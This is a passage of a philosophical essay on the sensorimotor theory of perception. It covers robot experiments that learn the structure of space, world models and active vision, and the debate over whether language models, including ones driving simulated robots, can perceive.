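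O'Regan, in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*, explains how much access he means. He is sure that missile guidance systems and thermostats feel nothing, although they too engage in sensorimotor interactions. He also denies that such a system would begin to feel if it became complex or adaptable enough, since economies are both and presumably feel nothing. This weakens the 2001 reply to Clark and Toribio, which relied partly on the simplicity of their robot.

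O'Regan argues that a robot would be conscious of a quality such as softness only if it knew what it was doing in a wider context. Suppose a dishwashing robot detects that sponges are soft and plates are hard, and therefore wipes the plate with the sponge rather than the sponge with the plate. It uses the softness, but O'Regan says that nobody would ordinarily call it conscious of the softness. Displaying a message that it was checking for softness wouldn't help, because its dishwashing routine could produce the message automatically. The robot would need to have in mind, for example, that it could be attending to the heat of the water or the sound of the television, or that it might be more pleasant to read a book.

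Knowing that a sponge is soft is different from feeling its softness, since one could learn the fact from a book. O'Regan explains that someone handling the sponge can also notice that moving their fingers changes the sensory input, and that a pin hidden inside would seize their attention. He adds that the input can change without the person doing anything, as when an insect in the sponge brushes against a finger, and calls this property insubordinateness. He claims that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than potential conscious access to facts like these.

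This account rules out conscious thermostats, but it also implies that newborn babies and frogs have very little consciousness. O'Regan accepts the "uncomfortable conclusion" that creatures with lesser mental capacities do not consciously feel pain as human adults do, if they feel it at all. This is a serious problem for his argument, because he defends the requirement of higher-order access as what people normally mean by "conscious", and people normally say that babies feel pain. He also suspects that an unconscious fear of losing what makes humans special leads people to resist the idea that machines could feel. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't answer the objection about babies.

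Paine, in *Heideggerian credentials?*, is sympathetic to much of O'Regan's approach but objects that it leaves out emotion, which may be needed for the sense of self that O'Regan wants the robot to have. O'Regan refuses to explain feeling by emotional systems in the brain, because he would then have to explain why those systems feel like anything. This only partly answers Paine's objection, because it is hard to see how a robot could find reading more pleasant than washing up if nothing mattered to it.

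### How a program could discover space

None of this explains how to give a robot mastery. *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2019) argues that the sensorimotor approach, though interesting, offers no concrete suggestions for building artificial perception. The most precise work on the problem concerns space, which is a good test because no sensor detects it. A robot's program receives numbers from its sensors and sends numbers to its motors, but nothing in those numbers indicates that the robot has a body in a three-dimensional room.

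Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) suggested in *Is there something out there?* that brains arrive at the notions of body, environment and space by trying to explain how their inputs depend on their outputs, using as few parameters as possible. They demonstrated a procedure that let a simulated organism work out how many independent rigid movements its world allows, without knowing how its sensors and muscles were connected.

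The procedure identifies spatial changes in input as those that either the body or the environment can produce. If a person steps to the left, the view changes just as it would if everything else moved to the right. Other changes can come about in only one of these ways. Narrowing the pupils dims the whole view, but moving the furniture does not. If a single lamp moves while everything else stays put, the view changes in a way that no movement of the body could produce.

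To count them, the program first moves the body while the environment stays still, and finds the number of independent ways in which the input varies, p. Next it keeps the body still while the environment changes, which gives a number e. When both change together, the input varies in b ways. A change that either side can produce contributes to both p and e but only once to b, so the number of shared changes is

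d = p + e − b.

Suppose a head can slide along a rail and adjust its pupil, so p = 2. Two lamps can slide separately along the same rail, so e = 2. When everything can move, the input varies in three ways rather than four, because sliding the head to the right has the same effect as sliding both lamps to the left. So b = 3 and d = 1, which is correct for a world with one dimension. The pupil doesn't add to d because moving the lamps can't reproduce its effect.

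In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues worked out a much richer case with a simulated rat's head. It had 90 sensors: two ears, eight whiskers and 40 light-sensitive cells in each of its two eyes. The simulation mixed the sensors' readings at random into 300 input signals, and the program controlled the head through 300 output signals that were also mixed up. This put the program in much the same position as O'Regan and Noë's engineers after the sea monster scrambled their cable.

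The head had 16 controls. Six set its position and orientation, and each eye had three for its direction and two for its pupil and eyelids. The program found that p was only 14, because an eye's pupil and eyelids both simply alter how much light gets in. The environment consisted of nine light sources that could each move in three dimensions, so e was 27. With no shared changes, the input would have varied in 14 + 27 = 41 ways when both head and lights moved. In fact it varied in 35, so d was 6. This is the right answer for three-dimensional space, in which a rigid object can slide in three independent directions and turn about three axes. (On a flat surface d would be 3, for two directions of sliding and one of turning.)

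The program also found which commands produced these six movements, so it could move the head as a rigid whole instead of twitching the eyes and eyelids at random. However, it could not tell sliding from turning, and the simulated senses responded without delay. It also needed a period in which the surroundings kept still, which a real environment may not provide. As with the straight line, the calculation shows that the information is available to a moving perceiver. But the rat did not use what it found, and O'Regan and Noë require a perceiver to be using its mastery.

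### A simulated arm and a walking robot

Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, asked how a robot could recognise that its sensor was back in the same place when the objects around it had changed. Their simulated arm moved in a plane and had three segments, four motors and, at its tip, a simple eye with six light-sensitive cells. Specifying the eye's position and orientation takes only three numbers, so the arm had one more motor than it needed and could hold the eye in the same place in many different postures.

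The arm isn't given the position of its eye, but it can detect when different postures produce the same input. Rearranging the ten lights around it changes the input, but postures that matched before still match each other. Each group of matching postures therefore corresponds to a viewpoint, however the lights are arranged. Laflaquière and colleagues used 2,500 sample postures to calculate how far apart the groups were in terms of motor commands. The resulting map had the structure of a plane combined with a circle, as expected for an eye that could move in two dimensions and turn all the way around.

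To find matching postures quickly, however, they gave the simulation equations describing the arm's geometry, which a robot starting with no prior knowledge would not have. In earlier work, they had used a neural network to learn the matches. Random exploration also becomes inefficient as the number of joints grows. And if the eye had an adjustable pupil, the method would count changes in pupil size as another dimension of space. The comparison of p, e and b avoids this mistake because it counts only changes that the environment can also produce.

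A robot must also discover that there is an environment distinct from its own body. In *Grounding Perception* (2018), Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues simulated a robot with one motor, which turned a sensor that measured the distance to a wall. The wall occasionally moved. The program recorded which combinations of motor position and distance tended to follow one another, and sorted them into groups. These groups matched the 15 positions of the wall. Within a group, the robot could predict what its movements would do. It could not cause a jump from one group to another, so a jump was a sign of something outside it. The method only worked if the wall moved less often than the robot did.

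In 2012 Matej Hoffmann and colleagues published experiments with a real robot, Puppy, which ran on four legs over different kinds of ground. The same shaking can come from different surfaces at different gaits, so Puppy's program related its sensor readings to its gait. It distinguished the surfaces better this way than from the sensor readings alone, and better still when it took a longer history of movements into account. Unlike the simulated rat, Puppy then put its knowledge of these contingencies to use, choosing gaits that kept it stable. But the result is also compatible with the view that perception is the processing of sensory data, because the gait is useful extra information for identifying the ground.

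### What newer robots add

Robots have become far more capable since then, but a robot's success at a task doesn't show what kind of knowledge produced it. *Grounding Perception* distinguishes a robot that only reacts to its input from one that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, and counts only the second as perceiving. This criterion is stricter than O'Regan and Noë's notion of mastery, which they apply to a missile without asking whether it predicts anything. The distinction is still useful, because two robots could do the same job equally well even if only one had learned how its movements change its input.

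Action-conditioned world models, which predict the next sensory input from the present input and a chosen action, come closer to explicitly learning how movements change sensations. A well-known example is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025. Its developers first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. They then used less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to train a version that takes actions into account. To move an object, a robot using this version receives a picture of the desired result. The model predicts the outcomes of various movements, and the robot begins the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. It then takes a new camera image and repeats the process.

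The model's predictions are fairly literally knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, and the robot uses them while it acts. But nearly all of the training resembles the experience of Held and Hein's carried kitten, which saw the world go by without controlling what it saw. Even the robot recordings came from people operating the arms. This need not disqualify the model, since O'Regan and Noë's definition concerns what a perceiver has mastered, not how it gained that mastery. The missile's mastery, for example, came from its engineers. A more serious limitation is that the camera stayed in one place while the arm moved, so the model learned how an arm's movements change a scene but not how the scene shifts when the viewer turns or steps forward. According to O'Regan and Noë, the contingencies tied to the viewer's own movement are what make seeing visual.

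Work on learned active vision addresses this gap. In *Eye, Robot* (2025), Justin Kerr and colleagues gave a robot a freely rotating mechanical eyeball. They trained the robot's arm to imitate human demonstrations using what the eye saw, and rewarded the eye whenever its view enabled the arm to predict the correct action. The eye learned to look at the things that mattered for the task without instructions on where to look. They also gave it sharper vision in the centre than at the edges, as in humans, which steadied its gaze and improved its tracking of objects. This system is much closer to O'Regan and Noë's picture of seeing as exploration. Yet the eye learned where to look to help the arm, which it could do without predicting how each turn would change its input. Neither system has anything close to the thought and planning that O'Regan and Noë require for awareness.

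The eye learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards they bring. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this approach has more in common with enactive ideas than most AI does. (Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.) A reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting, rather than depending on a fixed collection of examples gathered by other people. It can also judge a course of action by its later consequences.

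Rafiee and Sutton illustrate the difference with traffic lights. A system that has only watched videos may correctly predict that red follows yellow, but that knowledge doesn't help it when the light breaks down and someone has to stop the traffic. The example is a good argument against purely passive prediction, but a weaker one against a model that also predicts the results of actions. Rafiee and Sutton include world models among the methods that capture part of the link between action and perception.

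They see only a partial match with reinforcement learning. Most systems still process their input first and then choose an action, instead of treating perception as something the agent does. Designers treat the body as an implementation detail. The reward also comes from outside, whereas for a living thing success and failure depend on what it needs to stay alive. This last objection comes from the broader enactive tradition, which ties mind to life, and O'Regan and Noë need not share it. They allow that the missile has mastery even though it doesn't choose its target or need to hit it to survive.

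Rafiee and Sutton admit that they have not made these ideas measurable, and ask what would count as a higher degree of inseparability between action and perception. The goggle experiments suggest one test. An engineer could fit a robot's camera with a lens that reverses left and right, and change nothing else. If the robot has learned how its movements change its input, its predictions should fail in specific ways as soon as it moves. It should then recover by moving about, and faster than a robot that receives the same images without controlling the camera.

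## Can an AI system without a body perceive?

In a 2001 commentary published with O'Regan and Noë's article, Ned Block objected that the sensorimotor theory implies that an ordinary laptop could see. He imagined a person whose eyes can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark, and who is paralysed apart from some small movement such as blinking. So few lawful relations remain between this person's movements and what their eyes receive that a programmer could put them all into a laptop. Block argued that, according to the theory, the laptop would then have the same visual experience as the person, even though the person surely sees something and the laptop sees nothing.

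He anticipated the reply that paralysis might dim experience until hardly any difference remained. People who are completely paralysed for a while often report normal experience. As for the poor eyesight, he suggested putting half a ping-pong ball over each eye. He judged that the resulting experience contains much less information than ordinary sight but is no less vivid.

### What the laptop lacks

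O'Regan and Noë deny that their theory has this consequence. A laptop that stores the rules doesn't have mastery, because mastery is practical, and they find it hard to see how a machine without a body could have such know-how. They add that the disabled person has other senses and, if something glowing comes closer, feels its heat as the light grows. The laptop also cannot think or pay attention.

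The first two replies exclude the laptop only as Block described it. Someone could attach a light sensor with a shutter that the program opens and closes, and the laptop would then control its visual input about as well as the person does by blinking. A thermometer would let it detect heat. O'Regan and Noë could answer that the person, unlike the laptop, once had much fuller control and learned from it, but this answer wouldn't apply to someone born with both disabilities.

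O'Regan and Noë's answer to Block therefore depends mostly on thought and attention, and in 2001 it was safe to say that a laptop had neither. They even conceded that a laptop with understanding and a body that worked to some degree like ours would probably be perceptually conscious. So they objected to what the computer lacked, not to computers as such, and engineers have since supplied some of what was missing.

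### The charge of behaviourism

Block thought the laptop exposed a deeper mistake, behaviourism, by which he meant the view that two systems are mentally alike if they have the same capacities and dispositions to turn inputs into outputs. He compared two computers that do the same sums. One works in decimal, while the other converts the numbers to binary, does the sum and converts the answer back, and a built-in delay makes their timing match. They behave identically but compute differently. Block argued that either experience or a simple program without it could likewise link the same inputs to the same outputs.

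O'Regan and Noë answer with the example of goggles that swap left and right. A new wearer and an adapted wearer face the same sensorimotor contingencies, since turning the head shifts the image in the same unusual way for both. But their experiences differ because only the adapted wearer has mastered these contingencies.

This shows that O'Regan and Noë do not identify experience with the contingencies themselves. It is a weaker answer to the charge of behaviourism, because the two wearers behave differently. A behaviourist could point out that the newcomer reaches the wrong way for a cup. To match Block's example, O'Regan and Noë would need two systems that behave alike in every situation but differ in mastery.

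O'Regan and Noë say the brain must do more than link stimuli to responses. It must sort sensorimotor contingencies into categories, such as those for red and those for green, and make use of the fact that particular ones currently hold. These are claims about what happens inside the brain, so a behaviourist could not accept them as they stand. But O'Regan and Noë compare this use of categories to what "an expert system or AI device" might do. If so, they can't also hold that nothing in a program could amount to mastery of the contingencies, though they can still hold that a program needs a body to have anything to master.

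### Text, pictures and bodies

A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a large amount of writing. A text-only model is almost the reverse of O'Regan and Noë's missile, which has sensorimotor mastery but cannot think. The model can plan, reason and talk, but it makes no movements whose sensory effects it could master. Its output does affect its later input, since it continues from its own words and the user replies to them, but writing about a teapot doesn't give it a view of the teapot. By the 2001 definitions, it does not perceive the things it writes about.

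A model that also takes images receives only one view of the teapot. That does not necessarily rule out perception, because Noë allows for seeing without movement, as long as the perceiver understands how movement would change the view. An image model can often state correctly that walking round the teapot would bring its handle into view. But Noë holds that the relevant knowledge is practical and does not consist of such statements, and a model that has only ever received finished pictures has had no chance to acquire it.

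The case is less clear for models that crop and zoom an image while reasoning, as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did in 2025. If such a model cannot read a sign in a photograph, it can request an enlarged copy of that part, and then of another. Each command changes its input in a regular way, showing more detail and less of the surroundings. The model uses the result in its reasoning, and it uses the photograph as an outside memory that it can return to for details.

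On O'Regan and Noë's definitions, this model has some claim to perceive the photograph. It has much less claim to perceive the street in the photograph, because zooming in cannot reveal what is behind a parked car. The photograph also lacks grabbiness, because nothing in a still picture can suddenly change. Requesting a crop may show only that the model can use a tool. An engineer could test for mastery by secretly shifting every crop a little to the left. A model with mastery should detect the mismatch and start aiming further right, as a goggle wearer learns to do.

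Language models can now also control bodies. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice runs in different scenes and then ten scored attempts in new ones. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

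These systems meet several of the conditions that Block's laptop failed. The camera's view changes when the robot turns its head or steps forward, so the system has bodiliness, and the model uses that view to plan. It is harder to say whether the model has mastery. All it kept from practice was the notes and code it had written, which look very much like stored rules. Unlike the laptop, though, it worked out these rules by moving the robot and observing the results, and it then applied them while moving.

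Some other tests bear more directly on mastery. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models steer a simulated four-legged robot. In one task, the model orders a turn and must tell from the next camera picture whether the robot has turned far enough. In another, the testers silently corrupt the model's commands while the robot patrols four points, and the model must detect the drift and compensate. Both tasks require the model to compare the view it gets with the view its command should have produced. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on correcting turns, but it found a way around invisible walls in only 3 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 4.6.

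In these steering tasks, the language model set the robot's speed and direction, and a separate, previously trained network moved the legs. When models had to control the joints directly, they mostly failed. A defender of the theory might say that the mastery belongs to the network and the thinking to the language model, so neither perceives. But people can't state the detailed laws behind their own mastery either. O'Regan and Noë require that the perceiver use its exercise of mastery in thought, and a model that corrects a faulty turn seems to do something similar.

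Grabbiness is a bigger gap. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling the legs directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models managed less than one every two seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model prepared each command, so nothing could happen in that time to seize its attention. This may be temporary. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) already ranks language models first and second at controlling robots, ahead of systems designed for the purpose, though it adds that robots are still slow.

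Under the 2001 theory, a simulated body could count as a body, because a good simulation can reproduce the sensorimotor contingencies, which are the ways sensory input changes with movement. A model with such a body would perceive a simulated kitchen, which is a state of a computer, but it could still explore that kitchen by moving.

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, also takes virtually embodied language models seriously as candidates for consciousness, but for a different reason. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from public behaviour in a shared world, so people might come to apply them to such a system by getting to know it in that world. He also warns that a language model's human-like talk is best understood as role play. A model's statement that it sees the kitchen is therefore poor evidence that it does. How it explores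 the kitchen would be better evidence.

### Knowing about perception

Language models learn a lot about perception from text. A text-only model can derive the formula for Charles Lenay's light sensor on a jointed arm. Most people who wear the sensor could not derive it, but they can use the sensor to find the light.

In a 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues measured how much of people's sensory and motor knowledge language models had learned. They had models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings were of qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a thing is. Others were of how strongly people experience it through each sense, or how much they use their hands, feet or mouth to interact with it. The models agreed with people most on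 the ratings that had little to do with the senses, less on the sensory ratings and least on the ratings of bodily action. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that language alone yields "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge", though partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. The models in the study are now several generations old, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) still found a large and consistent difference between models and people in how they ground abstract concepts. For that paper, 21 models repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties of concepts. The paper also found features inside one model family that correspond to sensorimotor and social aspects of meaning.

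Models' poor ratings of sensory and motor strength fit the idea that a model without a body lacks something, but better ratings would not show that it had begun to perceive. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings. Those models learned from numbers and gained no senses. Stevan Harnad, who raised the objection about feeling in 2001, argues in *Language writ large* that language models completely lack the sensorimotor capacity that connects words to things. He suggests that some of their apparent understanding comes from constraints in language itself, which show up at very large scale. If he is right, a model could match every human rating without perceiving anything.

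### Predicting the lights and changing them

Noë has since become much more dismissive of machines. *LLMs don't know anything*, a short 2024 reply by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, is the source of the traffic-light example that Rafiee and Sutton use. Someone who has only watched the lights can predict the next colour without knowing what produces the sequence or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction from observations can provide this knowledge of causes, which people gain by acting.

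Suppose one person thinks that a timer controls all three lights in a traffic light, and another thinks that each light triggers the next. Both predict the same colours as long as the lights keep working, so watching for longer won't show who is right. Taking out the yellow bulb would, because red would then come on only if there were a timer.

It is less clear that this counts against language models. Their training text includes many accounts of what happened when somebody took out the bulb, so it is more than a record of the lights. Goddu and colleagues themselves say that people develop the idea of a cause from other people's actions as well as their own.

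Newer systems can also learn by intervening themselves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based environments that come without instructions, so a player must act to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and planned with them, which it could not have done merely by continuing a pattern it had watched. Berman and colleagues also found that, on simple control tasks with a natural end, such as balancing a pendulum, newer models were mostly no better than older ones at the first attempt but improved much more after seeing the results of their actions.

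These results don't address another argument by Goddu and colleagues, that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and has no tasks of its own, only the ones we give it. On this view, people use GPT-6 Astra to explore the games, and it doesn't really explore them itself. This argument no longer depends on the traffic light example, only on the claim that such a system cannot be an agent.

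Noë gives his reasons for that claim in his 2024 essay *Rage against the machine*. He writes that computers "don't actually do anything", not even compute. People, he argues, think because something is always bothering them. A pianist makes music by struggling with the instrument's demands, and speakers constantly question and revise the way they talk. For Noë, doing something is "entangled" with criticising how one does it. In his view, computers make moves in games that people invented, but they have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

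Siddharth Muthukrishnan, commenting on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024), reconstructs this as an argument that thinking or doing anything requires entanglement and that computers lack it. He objects that the requirement would exclude too much of what people do. It would also exclude most animals, since a frog catching a fly does not question the rules of fly-catching. Noë could appeal to a more basic kind of disturbance, the irritability that he says underlies having a world at all, which frogs presumably have. But then the frog would differ from the computer because it is alive, rather than because it reflects or argues.

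That idea belongs to the broader enactive tradition, to which Evan Thompson, Noë's co-author, has long contributed. On this view, a living thing constantly rebuilds itself from the matter and energy around it, and dies if it stops. Sugar is therefore good for a bacterium whether or not anyone else cares, whereas the right setting for a thermostat depends on what its owner wants. Perception, on this account, begins with things mattering to the perceiver. A robot that recharges its battery would not obviously count as a perceiver, because without power it stops moving but does not fall apart.

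The view has one clear advantage over the 2001 theory, which does little to explain why a perceiver should care about anything. But one can still ask why rebuilding oneself should feel like anything, a question much like the one O'Regan and Noë put to brain scientists.

The 2001 theory implies that a text-only model does not see, and it fits well with the point that watching is no substitute for acting. But it doesn't imply that no machine will ever have understanding. O'Regan and Noë credited a missile with mastery although it has no concerns of its own, and they thought that a laptop with understanding and a suitable body would probably be conscious. Noë could consistently keep the 2001 claim about what would follow if a machine had understanding and add that no machine ever will, but he would need a separate argument for the addition because the theory of perception doesn't provide one.

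### An indicator of embodiment

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues applied a version of the sensorimotor idea to AI systems in their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They listed 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness and proposed checking AI systems for them. One of these, which they call embodiment, requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and to use that model in perception or control. For example, a robot might predict that turning its camera will shift the whole scene, and so avoid mistaking the shift for movement in the room.

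This is close to O'Regan and Noë's requirement that a perceiver have mastery and be using it. But Butlin, Long and colleagues refer to an internal model, and they do not require a system to have a physical body, be alive or have standards of its own. One of the systems they assessed was a virtual rodent. In a 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they present such indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as proof either way.

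The case that a text-only model has this property is weak at best, because predicting how a user will reply is very different from predicting how a view will shift. The case is stronger for a humanoid robot controlled by a language model if the model's predictions guide its movements, but the robot's success at its tasks doesn't by itself show that they do. The clearest example may be a robot arm guided by V-JEPA 2, which chooses movements by predicting their outcomes, although it predicts abstract summaries of the scene rather than camera images. That robot cannot hold a conversation or explain what it is doing, so a system can have this property while lacking nearly everything O'Regan and Noë meant by thought.
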